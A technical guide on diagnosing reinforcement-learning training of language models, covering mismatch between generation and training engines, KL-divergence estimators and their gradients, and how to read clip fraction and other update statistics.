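| Top-p sampling in the engine only | Never positive, apart from rounding | Switch top-p off |
| Trainer tokenises the text again | Large from one position onwards | Compare the token ids, which should match exactly |
| Engines choose different experts | Mostly small, with a few very large values | Make the trainer reuse the engine's choices |
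| Rounding | Usually small, with both signs | Repeat in 32-bit arithmetic with fixed batches |

Top-p sampling drops the least likely tokens and divides the probabilities of the rest by their total, Z. With top-p at 0.9, Z is at least 0.9. If the generation engine reports the rescaled probabilities and the trainer doesn't rescale, δ is log Z, which lies between −0.105 and 0.

A fault can also go unnoticed if the generation engine reports the wrong probabilities. Yao and colleagues found that vLLM did not return the adjusted probabilities it sampled from, and wrote a patch. If the engine samples at a temperature of 0.7 but reports unadjusted probabilities, and the trainer also ignores the temperature, δ is close to zero despite the mismatch. The entropy comparison from step zero would still catch the mismatch.

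Old weights in the generation engine are hard to detect at a low learning rate because one missed transfer changes the probabilities very little. Verma recommends comparing the output for one prompt before and after copying the weights. Comparing log-probabilities is more sensitive, since the text may stay the same even when the weights change. The test works only if the new weights differ noticeably from the old ones, as with an adapter that has nonzero values.

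Some systems use slightly old weights on purpose, to keep the GPUs busy. Li, Zhou and Lan (2026), in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, separate the effect of age from rounding by having the trainer also score each token with the old weights:

log π_new,train − log π_old,gen = (log π_new,train − log π_old,train) + (log π_old,train − log π_old,gen)

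The first bracket is how far the policy has moved since the engine last received weights, and the second is δ, the numerical difference. In their runs with an engine that kept its initial weights, the policy's movement grew a hundredfold while δ stayed below 0.001 per token. With weights compressed to 8 bits, δ was about 0.02 per token, so that value is normal for a compressed model but suspicious for one in BF16.

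A test for rounding should score the responses in 32-bit arithmetic in both engines, as in the step-zero check. Raising precision in only one engine can give misleading results. When Ke and colleagues kept some intermediate values of one operation in 32 bits in the trainer alone, the mismatch rose in two of three models.

The batches need to be fixed because an inference engine can give different results for the same request depending on what else it is processing. In September 2025, the company Thinking Machines, quoted by Willison, identified varying batch sizes as the main reason that the same prompt gets different answers. The engine chooses its kernels, the GPU routines that do the arithmetic, partly by batch size. *Detent* (2026) reports that one such change altered 31 of 32 log-probabilities. Thinking Machines published batch-invariant kernels, which add numbers in the same order whatever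 the batch size. vLLM now has a batch-invariant mode too. According to vLLM's *Batch Invariance*, setting `VLLM_BATCH_INVARIANT=1` enables it on a sufficiently recent Nvidia GPU.

Rounding can cause large differences between the engines' token probabilities in mixture-of-experts models. These models send each token through a few of many sub-networks, called experts, and a tiny numerical difference can change which experts process the token. Yu and colleagues found that the outputs of a dense model, which doesn't select experts, differed between engines by no more than BF16 rounding would explain. The mixture-of-experts model had many extreme differences, which became more common as the engines used different experts in more layers. A large maximum difference in such a model therefore doesn't prove there is a bug, but it can still damage training.

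### The VeXact experiments

To test whether mismatch alone can ruin a run, Zhong and colleagues built VeXact, an inference engine that uses batch-invariant kernels and the same model code as the FSDP trainer, so its log-probabilities match the trainer's bit for bit. They then trained with VeXact and with vLLM under the same settings.

The first experiments trained Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, on maths problems with 64 GPUs and 512 responses per batch. They used REINFORCE, an older policy-gradient method that makes one update per batch and needs no probability ratio, so neither clipping nor the source of the old probabilities could affect the result. The vLLM run improved at first but degraded after step 280. Its training reward fell from 0.574 to 0.255, and its score on the AIME 2024 maths competition fell from 0.293 to 0.067. The VeXact run kept improving, reaching a training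 reward of 0.753 and an AIME score of 0.534. Each engine was run with only one random seed, but a gap this wide is unlikely to be chance.

The next experiment used GRPO to train the dense Qwen3-1.7B model. With VeXact, the training reward stayed around 0.93. With vLLM and recomputed probabilities, the reward fell from about 0.87 to about 0.40 during the first 650 steps, partly recovered, and dropped to nearly zero after step 1,665. With engine-supplied probabilities, the reward fell to about 0.4 and stayed there, without comparable spikes in the loss. Training with VeXact was also more stable with two other seeds, another maths dataset and a Llama model.

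The usual monitoring did not show the first decline. With recomputed probabilities, both estimates of update KL stayed almost flat and close to those of the VeXact run for 700 steps. Computed this way, the estimates compare the trainer's policy with its earlier policy, so they contain no information about the inference engine. Both estimates rose noticeably when they were computed with the engine's probabilities instead.

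Zhong and colleagues found an earlier sign by averaging −(ρ − 1)·A, the part of the policy loss that changes with the ratio, over unclipped tokens, separately for positive and negative advantages. Both averages stayed near zero when the denominator of ρ used the generation engine's probabilities, but they separated when it used recomputed ones, with a larger shift for negative advantages. A trainer that stores all three log-probabilities can log both versions with very little extra computation.

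### The update-direction test

Using the inference engine's probabilities makes the importance ratio's denominator correct, but the numerator and the gradient still come from the trainer. An update can therefore raise a token's probability in the trainer without raising it in the inference engine, which generates the next batch and usually serves the finished model. Liang, Tang and colleagues (2026) likewise argue in *The Mirage of Optimizing Training Policies* that the real objective is to improve the inference policy.

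Zhong and colleagues tested this by rescoring old responses after an update and checking whether each token's probability had moved in the direction of its advantage. In the first ten steps of training Qwen3-1.7B on grade-school maths problems, 17.3% of token probabilities moved against the advantage. They report that with VeXact, every token's probability moved in the right direction.

That last result is hard to take literally. Two responses to one prompt can begin with the same token, and GRPO can give one a positive advantage and the other a negative one. The token's probability can't both rise and fall, so one of the two must count as wrong unless the test treats such tokens separately. Many of the 17.3% may also be tokens whose probabilities barely changed. If numerical noise determines the direction of a token's change, the direction will be wrong about half the time, so the figure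 could arise from noise alone if this happened for about 35% of tokens.

A more informative version scores the batch in both engines before and after the update and counts the tokens whose probability rose in one engine and fell in the other. It should include only tokens whose probability moved by more than the typical |δ|. A high count means the trainer's improvements aren't reaching the generation engine, either because of numerical differences or because the new weights never arrived.

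### Learning rates and importance weights

*Beyond Precision* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that the mismatch between the two engines' token probabilities is not a fixed numerical error. When Qwen3-4B-Base was trained on maths, mismatch and gradient noise rose together, and accuracy collapsed around step 300. Cutting the learning rate from 1e-6 to 1e-7 kept the mismatch low with the same engines.

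A low learning rate throughout would waste the early, stable part of training, so the schedule lowers it only after a warning sign, a surge in response length. Around step 100, the average response grew from about 1,000 tokens to between 3,000 and 4,000. The schedule halves the learning rate at intervals of 1.8 times the step number of this surge, down to a tenth of its starting value. With this schedule, training stayed stable and reached a higher peak accuracy in both the 4B and an 8B model.

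The mismatch measure adds up differences over the whole response, so it can rise with length even if δ per token stays the same. But length can't be the full explanation, because the responses had already grown longer before the collapse.

Li and colleagues, by contrast, found that numerical differences stayed about constant. They limited their runs to 40 steps to avoid collapse, so the two results may describe different stages of training. Both results also fit a feedback loop in which mismatch biases the updates, and the updates move the weights to where the engines' probabilities differ more. Zhong and colleagues broke the loop by removing the mismatch, and *Beyond Precision* broke it by making the updates smaller. The main disagreement is over which remedy is reliable.

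A lower learning rate can also hide a bug. If the inference engine has old weights, smaller updates keep them closer to the current weights, and the run may look fixed. The causes in the table should be ruled out before anyone changes the learning rate.

The other common remedy is to correct the loss. Yao and colleagues multiply each token's loss by an importance weight,

w = min( π_old,train / π_old,gen , C )

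where the cap C, often 2, stops a few tokens from dominating. For the earlier token, w is 0.35/0.50 = 0.70. Multiplied by the recomputed ratio, it gives the current probability divided by the one the token was really sampled with, while clipping still applies only to the change in the policy. The cap is necessary because exact weights can be enormous. In a trained mixture-of-experts model, Yu and colleagues found that e^ε averaged 7 but its square averaged 9.2 million.

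The evidence on these weights conflicts. Zhong and colleagues came close to VeXact's results by combining capped weights with a rule that discards responses whose total mismatch is too high. In *Beyond Precision*, most corrections merely delayed the collapse, and only capped token weights prevented it. For LongCat-Next, capped weights delayed the collapse by just a few steps.

The LongCat team's bad tokens suggest that this is because a weight affects only its own token. A token with probabilities of 0.4 and 0.01 gets a weight of 0.025, which nearly removes it from the loss, but the unreliable text after it keeps its normal weight. Filtering responses by the geometric mean of their weights, as *When Speed Kills Stability* (Liu, Li and Fu, 2025) proposed, doesn't help either, because one weight of 0.025 among 1,000 tokens lowers the mean only to 0.996. The LongCat team instead discards a response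 if the two probabilities of any single token differ by more than a threshold.

The right correction also depends on what causes the mismatch. Li and colleagues trained a small model with importance weighting and measured its distance from a model trained without mismatch, where 1 is the distance between two mismatch-free runs. With an 8-bit engine, the distance was 0.74 and test accuracy was 43%, close to the 46.5% of a mismatch-free run. With an engine that kept its initial weights for all 40 steps, the distance was 4.5 and test accuracy was 21%.

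### Removing the mismatch

A third remedy is to bring the two engines' token probabilities closer together. *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (Qi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) replaced BF16 with FP16, another 16-bit format, which rounds eight times more finely but covers a smaller range of values. This reduced the mismatch and made training more stable. In the *Beyond Precision* experiments, however, changing the precision did not prevent collapse.

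Ke and colleagues changed much less. Some GPU routines keep intermediate results in 32 bits, while others round them to BF16 between operations. The researchers made the trainer round in the same places as vLLM, but only in the calculation that encodes token positions. This prevented collapse in all four models they trained and added at most about 2% to the trainer's computing time, although it reduced the average mismatch in Qwen3-1.7B by only 3.4%. The average mismatch is thus a poor guide to whether a run will collapse, and errors that repeatedly push in the same direction may matter more than larger random ones.

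Several systems now offer exact agreement between the generation and training engines. vLLM's *No More Train-Inference Mismatch* reported an open-source run in which vLLM and the TorchTitan trainer matched bit for bit on Qwen3 1.7B. PyTorch's *torch.compile for TorchTitan RL* (2026) lists this parity as a shipped feature. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reported two runs with identical curves, but an engine can repeat its own results exactly and still differ from the trainer.

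Jiang's IsoExec applies the same approach to vLLM and Megatron for the operations it covers. Steps took 25% longer, and rewards did not improve meaningfully over 50 steps. Fifty steps are too few to judge the benefit, since the vLLM run in the VeXact study looked healthy until step 280.

*Miles v0.1* (2026) reports a difference of exactly zero between SGLang's token probabilities and the trainer's in supported configurations. For this comparison, SGLang scores each finished response again in a single pass, as the trainer does, instead of reporting the probabilities from generation. The new probabilities could therefore still differ from the distribution that SGLang sampled from, and logging the original probabilities as well would show whether they do.

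Exact agreement makes bugs much easier to find, because rounding can no longer explain a nonzero δ. It also lets the trainer use the generation engine's log-probabilities without recomputing them. But as *AReaL-TIK* (2026) notes, consistent kernels do not make different versions of the policy interchangeable, so the trainer still has to check which weights generated each response.

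## Measuring KL from samples during the run

The reference KL should rise from zero once the optimiser starts changing the policy, and its curve is the main record of how far the policy has drifted. The logged value is only an estimate. Computing the exact KL over whole responses would require summing over every response the policy could generate, which is 50,257⁵³ terms for 53-token responses with GPT-2's vocabulary. Computing the exact KL at each position is feasible, but for 512 responses of that length the trainer would have to hold about 5.5 gigabytes of log-probabilities per model. The sampled tokens' log-probabilities take up about 0.1 megabytes, so most trainers estimate KL from those alone.

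### Three estimators

Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, gives three formulas for a token sampled from the policy:

k1 = log π − log π_ref

k2 = ½ (log π − log π_ref)²

k3 = (π_ref/π − 1) − log(π_ref/π)

Applied to the three tokens from the earlier example, they give similar averages from very different terms.

| Token | k1 | k2 | k3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.3315 | 0.0549 | 0.0616 |
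| 2 | −0.0426 | 0.0009 | 0.0009 |
| 3 | 0.6351 | 0.2017 | 0.1650 |
| Mean | 0.087 | 0.086 | 0.076 |

Two of the three k1 terms are negative, but k2 and k3 are never negative. k1 is unbiased, meaning its average over many samples equals the true KL, but it is noisy because its positive and negative terms mostly cancel. k2 is less noisy but biased. k3 adds π_ref/π − 1 to k1. This extra term averages zero over tokens sampled from π, so k3 is also unbiased. The term is large when k1 is very negative, so it offsets those values and removes much of the noise.

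Schulman tested the three estimators on pairs of normal distributions. When the true KL was 0.005, the standard deviation of a single sample was 20 times the true value for k1 and 1.42 times for k2 and k3. k2's bias was 0.2%. When the true KL was 0.5, the standard deviations for k1, k2 and k3 were 2, 1.73 and 1.7 times the true value, and k2 was 25% too high on average. Schulman concluded that k3 appears to be strictly better than the other two.

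This fails when the policy is much more confident than the reference model, which may well happen after long training. *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tests a similar case by sampling from a narrow normal distribution and comparing it with a wide one. The true KL was 1.134. In four trials of 10,000 samples, k1 gave between 1.126 and 1.135, while k3 gave between 0.66 and 0.98.

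A two-token example shows why. Suppose the reference model gives each token a probability of 0.5, and the policy gives them 0.9999 and 0.0001. The true KL is 0.692. When the policy samples the likely token, k1 is 0.693 and k3 is 0.193. About once in 10,000 tokens it samples the unlikely one, and k3 is then 4,990. k3 is still right on average, but its estimate is far too low in most batches and far too high in a few. Logging k1 alongside k3 takes almost no extra compute and makes the discrepancy visible.

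Using more of the next-token distribution also reduces the noise. *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025) computes the exact KL at each position of the sampled responses. To save memory, *EMA Policy Gradient* (Zhang and Ba, 2026) computes only the most likely tokens' contribution exactly and samples one token from the rest.

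### Negative KL

A batch average of k1 can be negative by chance, even though the true KL cannot. When the two models are close, the standard deviation of k1 is about √(2·KL), so the chance of a negative average depends on the total KL of all the tokens in the batch. The average is negative in about 16% of batches if the total is 2 nats, and in about one in 700 if it is 18 nats. A batch of 27,000 tokens reaches 18 nats at a KL of 0.0007 nats per token, so with batches of that size negative averages should stop soon after the run starts.

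Persistent negative values suggest that the sampled tokens did not come from the distribution the trainer is scoring. Hugging Face's *Training FAQ*, an older guide to its TRL library, names top-k sampling, which allows only the k most likely tokens, as one cause. Suppose k is 2, the reference model gives the two allowed tokens probabilities of 0.50 and 0.30, and the policy gives them 0.40 and 0.25. The policy has moved probability to tokens that the sampler never picks. Both k1 terms are negative, and they average −0.21 however large the batch is. The true KL is about 0.06 if the remaining tokens are counted as one.

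In the same example k3 gives 0.02, which looks healthy. According to PyTorch's documentation page *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate*, k3 stays nonnegative on tokens from another source but no longer estimates either model's KL from the other. If a trainer logs only k3, the negative value that would signal the fault never appears. The average of π_ref/π is a useful extra check. It should be close to 1, and here it is 1.23. A positive k1 doesn't rule out the fault, because k1 would be positive and too high if the policy had put more probability on the two allowed tokens than the reference model does.

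A forced minimum length has a similar effect, because the sampler blocks the EOS token until the response is long enough. Suppose the policy raises the probability of EOS from 0.01 to 0.50 and leaves the proportions among the other tokens unchanged. Every token it can sample now has a k1 of log(0.50/0.99) = −0.68. Over 20 forced tokens that totals −13.7 nats, and with β at 0.05 the formula R = r − β·KL adds 0.68 to the reward even though the text hasn't changed. (Hugging Face says the policy lowers the probability of EOS, but that would make the sampled tokens more likely and k1 positive.) Hugging Face warns that a policy can often exploit such a bug more easily than learn the real reward.

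Padding can also make the measured KL negative if the completion mask lets it through, since the policy never sampled those tokens. For example, if a response has 20 real tokens with a total KL of 2 nats, followed by 33 padding slots with a k1 of −0.1 each, the sum is −1.3 nats. Scoring the response again with more padding shows whether this is the cause, because extra padding should not change the KL.

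To rule out the sampler, Hugging Face recommends switching off top-k, top-p and the minimum length. Huang and colleagues found that OpenAI's 2019 code also sampled from the full vocabulary. If the KL is still negative with these settings, the remaining possible causes are the mask, the temperature and a mismatch between the engines.

### Flat and jumping KL

A KL that stays at zero means either that the policy isn't changing or that the reference model is changing with it. The reference model can change this way when the code stores a pointer to the policy instead of a copy. To tell the two cases apart, an engineer can save one response with its step-zero log-probabilities and later score it again with both models. If both models still give the original values, the policy isn't changing, and if both give new values, the reference model is changing too.

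Some methods move the reference model during training, for example by periodically replacing it with the current policy, so a low KL doesn't mean low drift. The logged KL drops to zero at each reset while the distance from the original model keeps growing. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) shows that if each round trains to its optimum, *k* rounds with a penalty of β end at the same policy as one round with β/k. Five rounds at 0.05 therefore allow as much drift as one at 0.01. In the paper's experiments, resets and a single round with a weaker penalty reached similar reward-model scores, but resets led to a significantly higher true reward.

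Zhang and Ba instead use a moving average of the policy's past weights as the reference, updated at each step by

θ_avg ← η·θ_avg + (1 − η)·θ

If the policy moves at a steady pace, this average trails it by about 1/(1 − η) steps, or 100 steps when η = 0.99, so the KL levels off even though the policy keeps moving. In such runs, occasionally measuring KL against the step-zero model shows the total drift.

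Even the KL against a fixed reference model can look normal while a run fails, much as the update KL stayed flat while reward fell under engine mismatch.

When the KL jumps, the engineer should look at individual tokens before changing any settings, using a list like the one for engine mismatch, sorted by absolute k1. In the two-token example, one rare token with a k3 of 4,990 would raise the average over 27,000 tokens by 0.18 nats but lower the k1 average by only 0.0003. A jump in k3 alone points to a few unlikely tokens. If both estimates jump and the large differences are spread over most responses, the policy has probably taken too large a step or the trainer has loaded a different reference model. Large differences at the same position in every response, such as the last token, suggest a masking or template bug.

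### Nats per token and nats per response

Published KL thresholds often don't transfer between programs, because some sum the per-token terms over a response and others average them. Hugging Face's PPO trainer sums them. The TRL guide recommends keeping KL between 0 and 10, but with a sum, the same drift per token can fall inside or outside that range depending on response length.

| Response length | KL per token | KL per response |
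|---|---|---|
| 53 tokens | 0.05 nats | 2.65 nats |
| 200 tokens | 0.05 nats | 10 nats |
| 2,000 tokens | 0.05 nats | 100 nats |

A limit of 10 would give no useful warning if applied to a per-token average, because the policy would by then be giving its typical token about 22,000 times the probability that the reference model does. Per-response KL can also rise only because responses are getting longer, so logging both per-token and per-response KL avoids confusion.

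The effect of the penalty coefficient β also depends on whether the code sums or averages KL over tokens. With β at 0.05 and a total KL of 10 nats over a 200-token response, the penalty is 0.5 if the code sums and 0.0025 if it averages.

### Testing that the penalty acts

The log can show a KL curve even when the penalty has no effect on training. The trainer may compute KL only for the log, or a configuration file may set β to zero. The loss may also include the penalty in a form that has no effect on average.

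The simplest test is a set of short runs that differ only in β, for example zero, the planned value and 100 times the planned value. KL per token at a given step should fall as β rises. At the highest setting, it should stay close to zero and the reward should barely move. If all three KL curves coincide, the penalty isn't acting. If the trainer skips the KL calculation when β is zero, a value such as 0.000001 works instead.

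If β is too large, this check can fail even when the penalty is implemented correctly. Zhang and Ba's analysis of plain gradient steps implies that, with a fixed reference model, the penalty is stable only if the learning rate times β times the largest curvature of the KL is below 2. Above that, each correction overshoots by more than the error it corrects, and the KL grows. If only the highest β fails, it is worth repeating the run with a tenth of that value.

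Liu and colleagues ran a version of this test when they trained a 1.5B model on maths with k1 in the loss. At a β of 0.5, its curves were nearly indistinguishable from those of a run with no penalty.

A stricter test starts from a checkpoint that has already drifted, sets every reward to zero and keeps the original reference model. Only the penalty then trains the policy, so the KL should fall. (Starting from the reference model itself would show nothing, because the penalty has no gradient there.) Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, ran this test on a toy policy that chose among 100 options. The KL fell with a correct gradient and rose with k1 in the loss. It also fell with k3 in the loss, though more slowly, so a falling KL doesn't show that the penalty's gradient is the intended one.

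### Gradient errors from KL estimators

An estimator can give the right KL value and still train the policy wrongly. Automatic differentiation treats the sampled tokens as fixed, although changing the weights also changes how often the policy samples each one. For a single token, the correct gradient of the KL is

∇KL = average of (log π − log π_ref) · ∇log π

Minimising the penalty makes the sampled token less likely if the coefficient of ∇log π is positive and more likely if it is negative. The table lists this coefficient for each estimator placed in the loss, using the three tokens from before and two extreme cases.

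| log π − log π_ref | k1 | k2 (correct) | k3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 1 | −5 | −147 |
| −0.3315 | 1 | −0.33 | −0.39 |
| −0.0426 | 1 | −0.04 | −0.04 |
| 0.6351 | 1 | 0.64 | 0.47 |
| 5 | 1 | 5 | 0.99 |

With k1, the multiplier on the gradient of log π is always 1, so the reference model has no influence on this term's gradient. The gradient also averages to zero over samples from the policy, so it contributes only noise. For example, if a policy gives two tokens probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, the gradient of log π with respect to the first token's logit is 0.3 when the policy samples that token and −0.7 when it samples the other, and the average is 0.7 × 0.3 − 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.

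The biased estimator, k2, has the correct gradient, but k3, which GRPO made popular, has the gradient of the KL with the two models swapped, KL(π_ref‖π). (Tang and Munos call this the reverse KL, while most other papers call it the forward KL.) Tang and Munos regard k3's gradient as an accident, because it comes entirely from the term that Schulman added to reduce noise. Scaling that term by any constant leaves the estimated value unbiased but scales the strength of the penalty by the same constant.

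The difference matters little while the policy is close to the reference model. When Tang and Munos trained an 8B Llama model on maths with β at 0.001, k3 and the correct gradient gave about the same reward at each level of KL. They also trained an 8B model to imitate a 70B model, starting from a large KL. The correct gradient reduced the KL steadily, while k3 made little progress.

Putting the penalty in the reward, as PPO does, makes each token's multiplier depend on the differences of later tokens as well as its own, whereas in the loss it depends only on its own. In the loss, k2 gives the three tokens multipliers of −0.33, −0.04 and 0.64. With k1 in the reward, a discount of 1 and no baseline, they are 0.26, 0.59 and 0.64. The first token is pushed in the opposite direction because a later token has a large positive difference. Only k1 in the reward gives the correct gradient for the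 KL of whole responses. Liu and colleagues proved that k1 in the reward and k2 in the loss are equivalent, but they treated each response as a single action, so the result doesn't apply to a loss that squares each token's difference separately.

*A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron et al., 2025) compared four of these arrangements by training Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on maths problems, with β from 0.05 to 1.

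| Estimator and place | Average gradient | Result |
|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward | Correct for whole responses | Stable, best results of the four |
| k1 in the loss | Zero | Like no penalty, or unstable |
| k3 in the reward | Biased | Partial or complete collapse |
| k3 in the loss | KL with the models swapped, token by token | Stable, weaker results |

At a β of 0.05, using k1 in the reward beat using k3 in the loss by a relative 6% on maths and 19% on science questions for Qwen. For Llama, the gains were 16% on maths and 4% on science.

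The collapse with k3 in the reward probably happens because k3 is positive even for a token that the policy already uses less than the reference model does. The penalty makes that token rarer still, which raises its k3 further. Hugging Face's PPO trainer puts its KL penalty in the reward and offers k3 as an alternative to the default k1, so changing one setting creates this configuration.

Unlike Shah and colleagues, Zhang and Ba argue that the KL penalty should be applied token by token in the loss when reasoning traces are long and rewards are reliable. They argue that penalizing a token for the KL of later tokens doesn't help in this setting. With their method, a 1.5B model scored 53.9% on a maths olympiad benchmark, against 50.8% with ordinary GRPO. But the method also changed the reference model and the estimator, so the gain may not come from the placement. The comparison by Shah and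 colleagues has a similar weakness, since k1 in the reward and k3 in the loss differ in both placement and KL direction. They didn't test k2, which would have separated the two effects.

Shah and colleagues also used tasks with checkable answers. A lower β gave better results on these tasks, and in a test on code, using no penalty worked best. RLHF with a learned reward model depends more on the penalty, so the size of the gains may differ there, but k1 in the loss has an average gradient of zero on any task.

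These gradients are correct only for tokens sampled from the current policy, so later updates on a batch need the probability-ratio weights that TRL's GRPO code got wrong. PPO applies them automatically when the penalty is part of the reward. Liu and colleagues report that programs with a separate KL loss usually leave them out. *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) identifies and corrects a weighting error in GRPO's KL term. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) points out that even k2 is biased without the weights.

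The same paper combines two estimators as k2 − sg(k2) + sg(k3), where sg marks a quantity that the code treats as a constant when it computes gradients. This expression has the value of k3 and the gradient of k2, so the logged KL is unbiased and the penalty pushes each token's probability in the right direction. The penalty still ignores each token's effect on later tokens.

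## Reading clip fraction and other update statistics

The reference KL accumulates over the whole run, so a single bad update barely changes it. Trainers therefore also log statistics for each update. The best known is the clip fraction, the share of tokens for which PPO's limit on the probability ratio takes effect, though programs differ in how they count those tokens.

### Two ways to count clipped tokens

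With ε at 0.2, clipping removes a token's gradient only if its ratio is above 1.2 and its advantage is positive, or if its ratio is below 0.8 and its advantage is negative. Other tokens with ratios outside the range 0.8 to 1.2 keep their gradients.

To compute the clip fraction, some code counts every token whose probability ratio ρ is outside the clipping range. Other code computes both the unclipped loss, −ρA, where A is the advantage, and the clipped loss, as Lambert does, and counts only the tokens whose clipped loss is larger. The two counts can differ widely.

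| Ratio | Advantage | Unclipped loss | Clipped loss | Outside the range | Gradient removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.30 | +1 | −1.30 | −1.20 | Yes | Yes |
| 1.25 | −1 | 1.25 | 1.20 | Yes | No |
| 0.70 | +0.5 | −0.35 | −0.40 | Yes | No |
| 1.05 | −0.5 | 0.525 | 0.525 | No | No |

Counting ratios outside the range gives 75%, and counting removed gradients gives 25%. Research papers do not always distinguish the two. *Probing RLVR Training Instability through the Lens of Objective-Level Hacking* (Dong, Fu et al., 2026) defines clipped tokens as all those outside the range and gives them zero weight in its analysis, although its loss function keeps the gradient for some of them.

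Logging both the number of tokens outside the clip range and the number that lost their gradient to clipping is useful. A correct update mostly moves token probabilities in the direction of their advantages, so most tokens outside the range should have lost their gradient. If numerical noise moved the ratios, only about half will have lost it. If the code wrongly negates the finished loss, almost none will have, and a trainer that logs only removed gradients will report a clip fraction near zero while the ratios move far from 1.

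The clip fraction also depends on whether the denominator includes padding. One clipped token in a 20-token response is 5% of the response but 1.9% of a padded array with 53 slots. Averaging over passes lowers the figure too, since the first pass should contribute zero. A run with clip fractions of 0, 2, 4 and 6% on its four passes logs an average of 3%.

### A clip fraction of zero

A clip fraction of zero is normal with one update per batch, because every ratio is one. If a run makes several updates per batch and the clip fraction is still zero, other statistics narrow down the cause.

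| Cause | Variance of ratios | Policy gradient norm | Spread of advantages | Reference KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One update per batch | 0 | Normal | Normal | Rises normally |
| Old log-probabilities refreshed before every update | 0 | Normal | Normal | Rises, perhaps too fast |
| Stored log-probabilities used as the current ones | 0 | 0 | Normal | Flat |
| Learning rate far too low | Tiny but above 0 | Normal | Normal | Rises very slowly |
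| Same reward for every response in each group | 0 or tiny | Near 0 | 0 | Nearly flat |

You can tell the top two rows apart only by checking the configuration. If it specifies four passes and every ratio is one on all of them, the trainer has a bug. In PPO, the gradient norm should cover only the policy, because the value model's gradient can keep the combined norm well above zero even when the policy's gradient is zero.

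The clip fraction is also zero when the clip range is too wide, but the variance of the ratios is then normal. GSPO's single ratio for a whole response stays much closer to one than a token's ratio does, so Dong and colleagues clip it at 0.9997 and 1.0004. Leaving the range at 0.2 effectively disables clipping. Verma reports that this mistake produced an invalid loss and a gradient norm of about a million on the first step. The clip range cannot affect the first update, because all ratios are one at that point, so either a later update in that step failed or the run had another fault.

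### A high clip fraction

A high clip fraction means that the updates are too large or that the stored and recomputed log-probabilities don't match. Logging the clip fraction for each update within a batch usually shows which is the cause. It starts at zero and grows if the updates are too large, but if the log-probabilities don't match, it is already high on the first minibatch and stays high even with a learning rate of zero.

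Verma measured the mismatch when the generation engine used weights compressed to 4 bits, and found that 18.6% of the ratios fell outside 0.8 to 1.2. Verma describes all of these as clipped, but probably only about half lost their gradient.

In mixture-of-experts models, the two causes can combine. According to Verma, about 10% of the experts change from one update to the next, so a token's old and new probabilities come from partly different networks. The largest ratios grow, the clip fraction rises towards 100%, and the gradients can become invalid in under 50 steps. Verma recommends GSPO or a learning rate two to ten times lower.

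### Published ranges and bands from known-good runs

Lambert's course lists a clip fraction of 5–30% as healthy and 0% or more than 50% as unhealthy, but labels these ranges as illustrative. They fit published runs badly. OpenAI's 2019 code clipped 0.46% of tokens over its first two epochs, and the replay with PyTorch's more aggressive Adam clipped 2.0%. Both values are below the healthy range, and the PyTorch run is closer to it even though it was the worse run.

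Dong and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model with four updates per batch. Clipping token ratios at 0.8 and 1.2 gave clip fractions between 0.24% and 0.35%. The GSPO run, in which the engine mismatch did not grow abnormally, had clip fractions of 15.3% at step 4 and 8.5% at step 400. Verma's 18.6% is in the middle of the healthy range, even though a fault caused it.

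Hugging Face's *Logging*, an old guide to TRL, reports that the value model's clip fraction is often between 0.3 and 0.6. Value clipping limits how far a prediction can move, measured in units of reward, so multiplying all rewards by ten changes this fraction even if the policy stays the same.

A more useful band comes from several known-good runs with the same model, learning rate, clip range, number of updates and counting method. The engineer should compare runs at the same step, because most of these statistics change during training. The band also has to be wider than the range observed, because if it only extends from the lowest to the highest of *n* good runs, another good run will fall outside it at a given step with probability 2/(*n* + 1), or one in three for five runs.

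Counting noise also sets a minimum width for the band. If OpenAI's clip fraction of 0.46% represents only 7 clipped tokens, chance would typically move that count by two or three, so the fraction could range from about 0.3% to 0.6%. Raising an alert only when a statistic stays outside its band for ten steps in a row reduces false alarms. The last step is to break a short run on purpose, for example by leaving dropout on or tripling the learning rate, and check that the statistics leave their bands.

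### Ratio extremes and update KL

The clip fraction counts unusually large changes in token probability, which the update KL averages with all the others. In the figures that Huang and colleagues published, the update KL is half the mean squared change in log-probability (the k2 estimator), so the typical change is √(2·KL). For OpenAI's code this is √(2 × 0.00037) = 0.027, or about 3%. If the changes were normally distributed with that spread, practically no token would reach 0.18, the logarithm of 1.2. The clipping therefore came from a few tokens that moved much further than the rest. A rise in clip fraction with a steady update KL points to more such tokens, and a rise in both suggests that the whole policy is moving faster.

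The largest ratio matters because clipping doesn't limit every token. A token with an advantage of −1 and a ratio of 10 keeps its gradient, which is ten times as large as it would be at a ratio of 1. Hugging Face advises PPO users to investigate if `val/ratio` reaches values like 2 or 1,000, but this metric is a mean, so one token with a ratio of 1,000 among 27,000 normal ones raises it only to 1.04. Its companion, `val/ratio_var`, is the variance of that mean, so it hides such outliers too. The trainer should log the maximum and minimum ratios over individual tokens, with their advantages.

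### Entropy, gradients and advantages

Entropy measures how evenly the policy spreads its probability over possible next tokens. Hugging Face's PPO trainer logs two versions. `policy/entropy_avg` is the average per token during the updates, while `objective/entropy` sums −log p over the tokens in each sampled response. At 0.5 nats per token, a 53-token response gives a `policy/entropy_avg` of 0.5 and an `objective/entropy` of about 26.5. If responses become half as long, `objective/entropy` halves even if the policy is no more certain of each token.

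The gradient norm shows how strongly a batch pushes on the weights. It is most useful when recorded before the trainer caps it, usually at 1.0, because norms of 1 and 50 both become 1.0 after the cap.

Whitening gives the advantages a fixed mean and spread, so PPO users need to log the values before whitening. In GRPO, when code normalises *n* rewards by their own mean and standard deviation (dividing by *n* − 1 in the variance), no advantage can exceed (*n* − 1)/√*n*, which is 1.5 for a group of four. A larger value shows that the code isn't grouping responses as the engineer believes.

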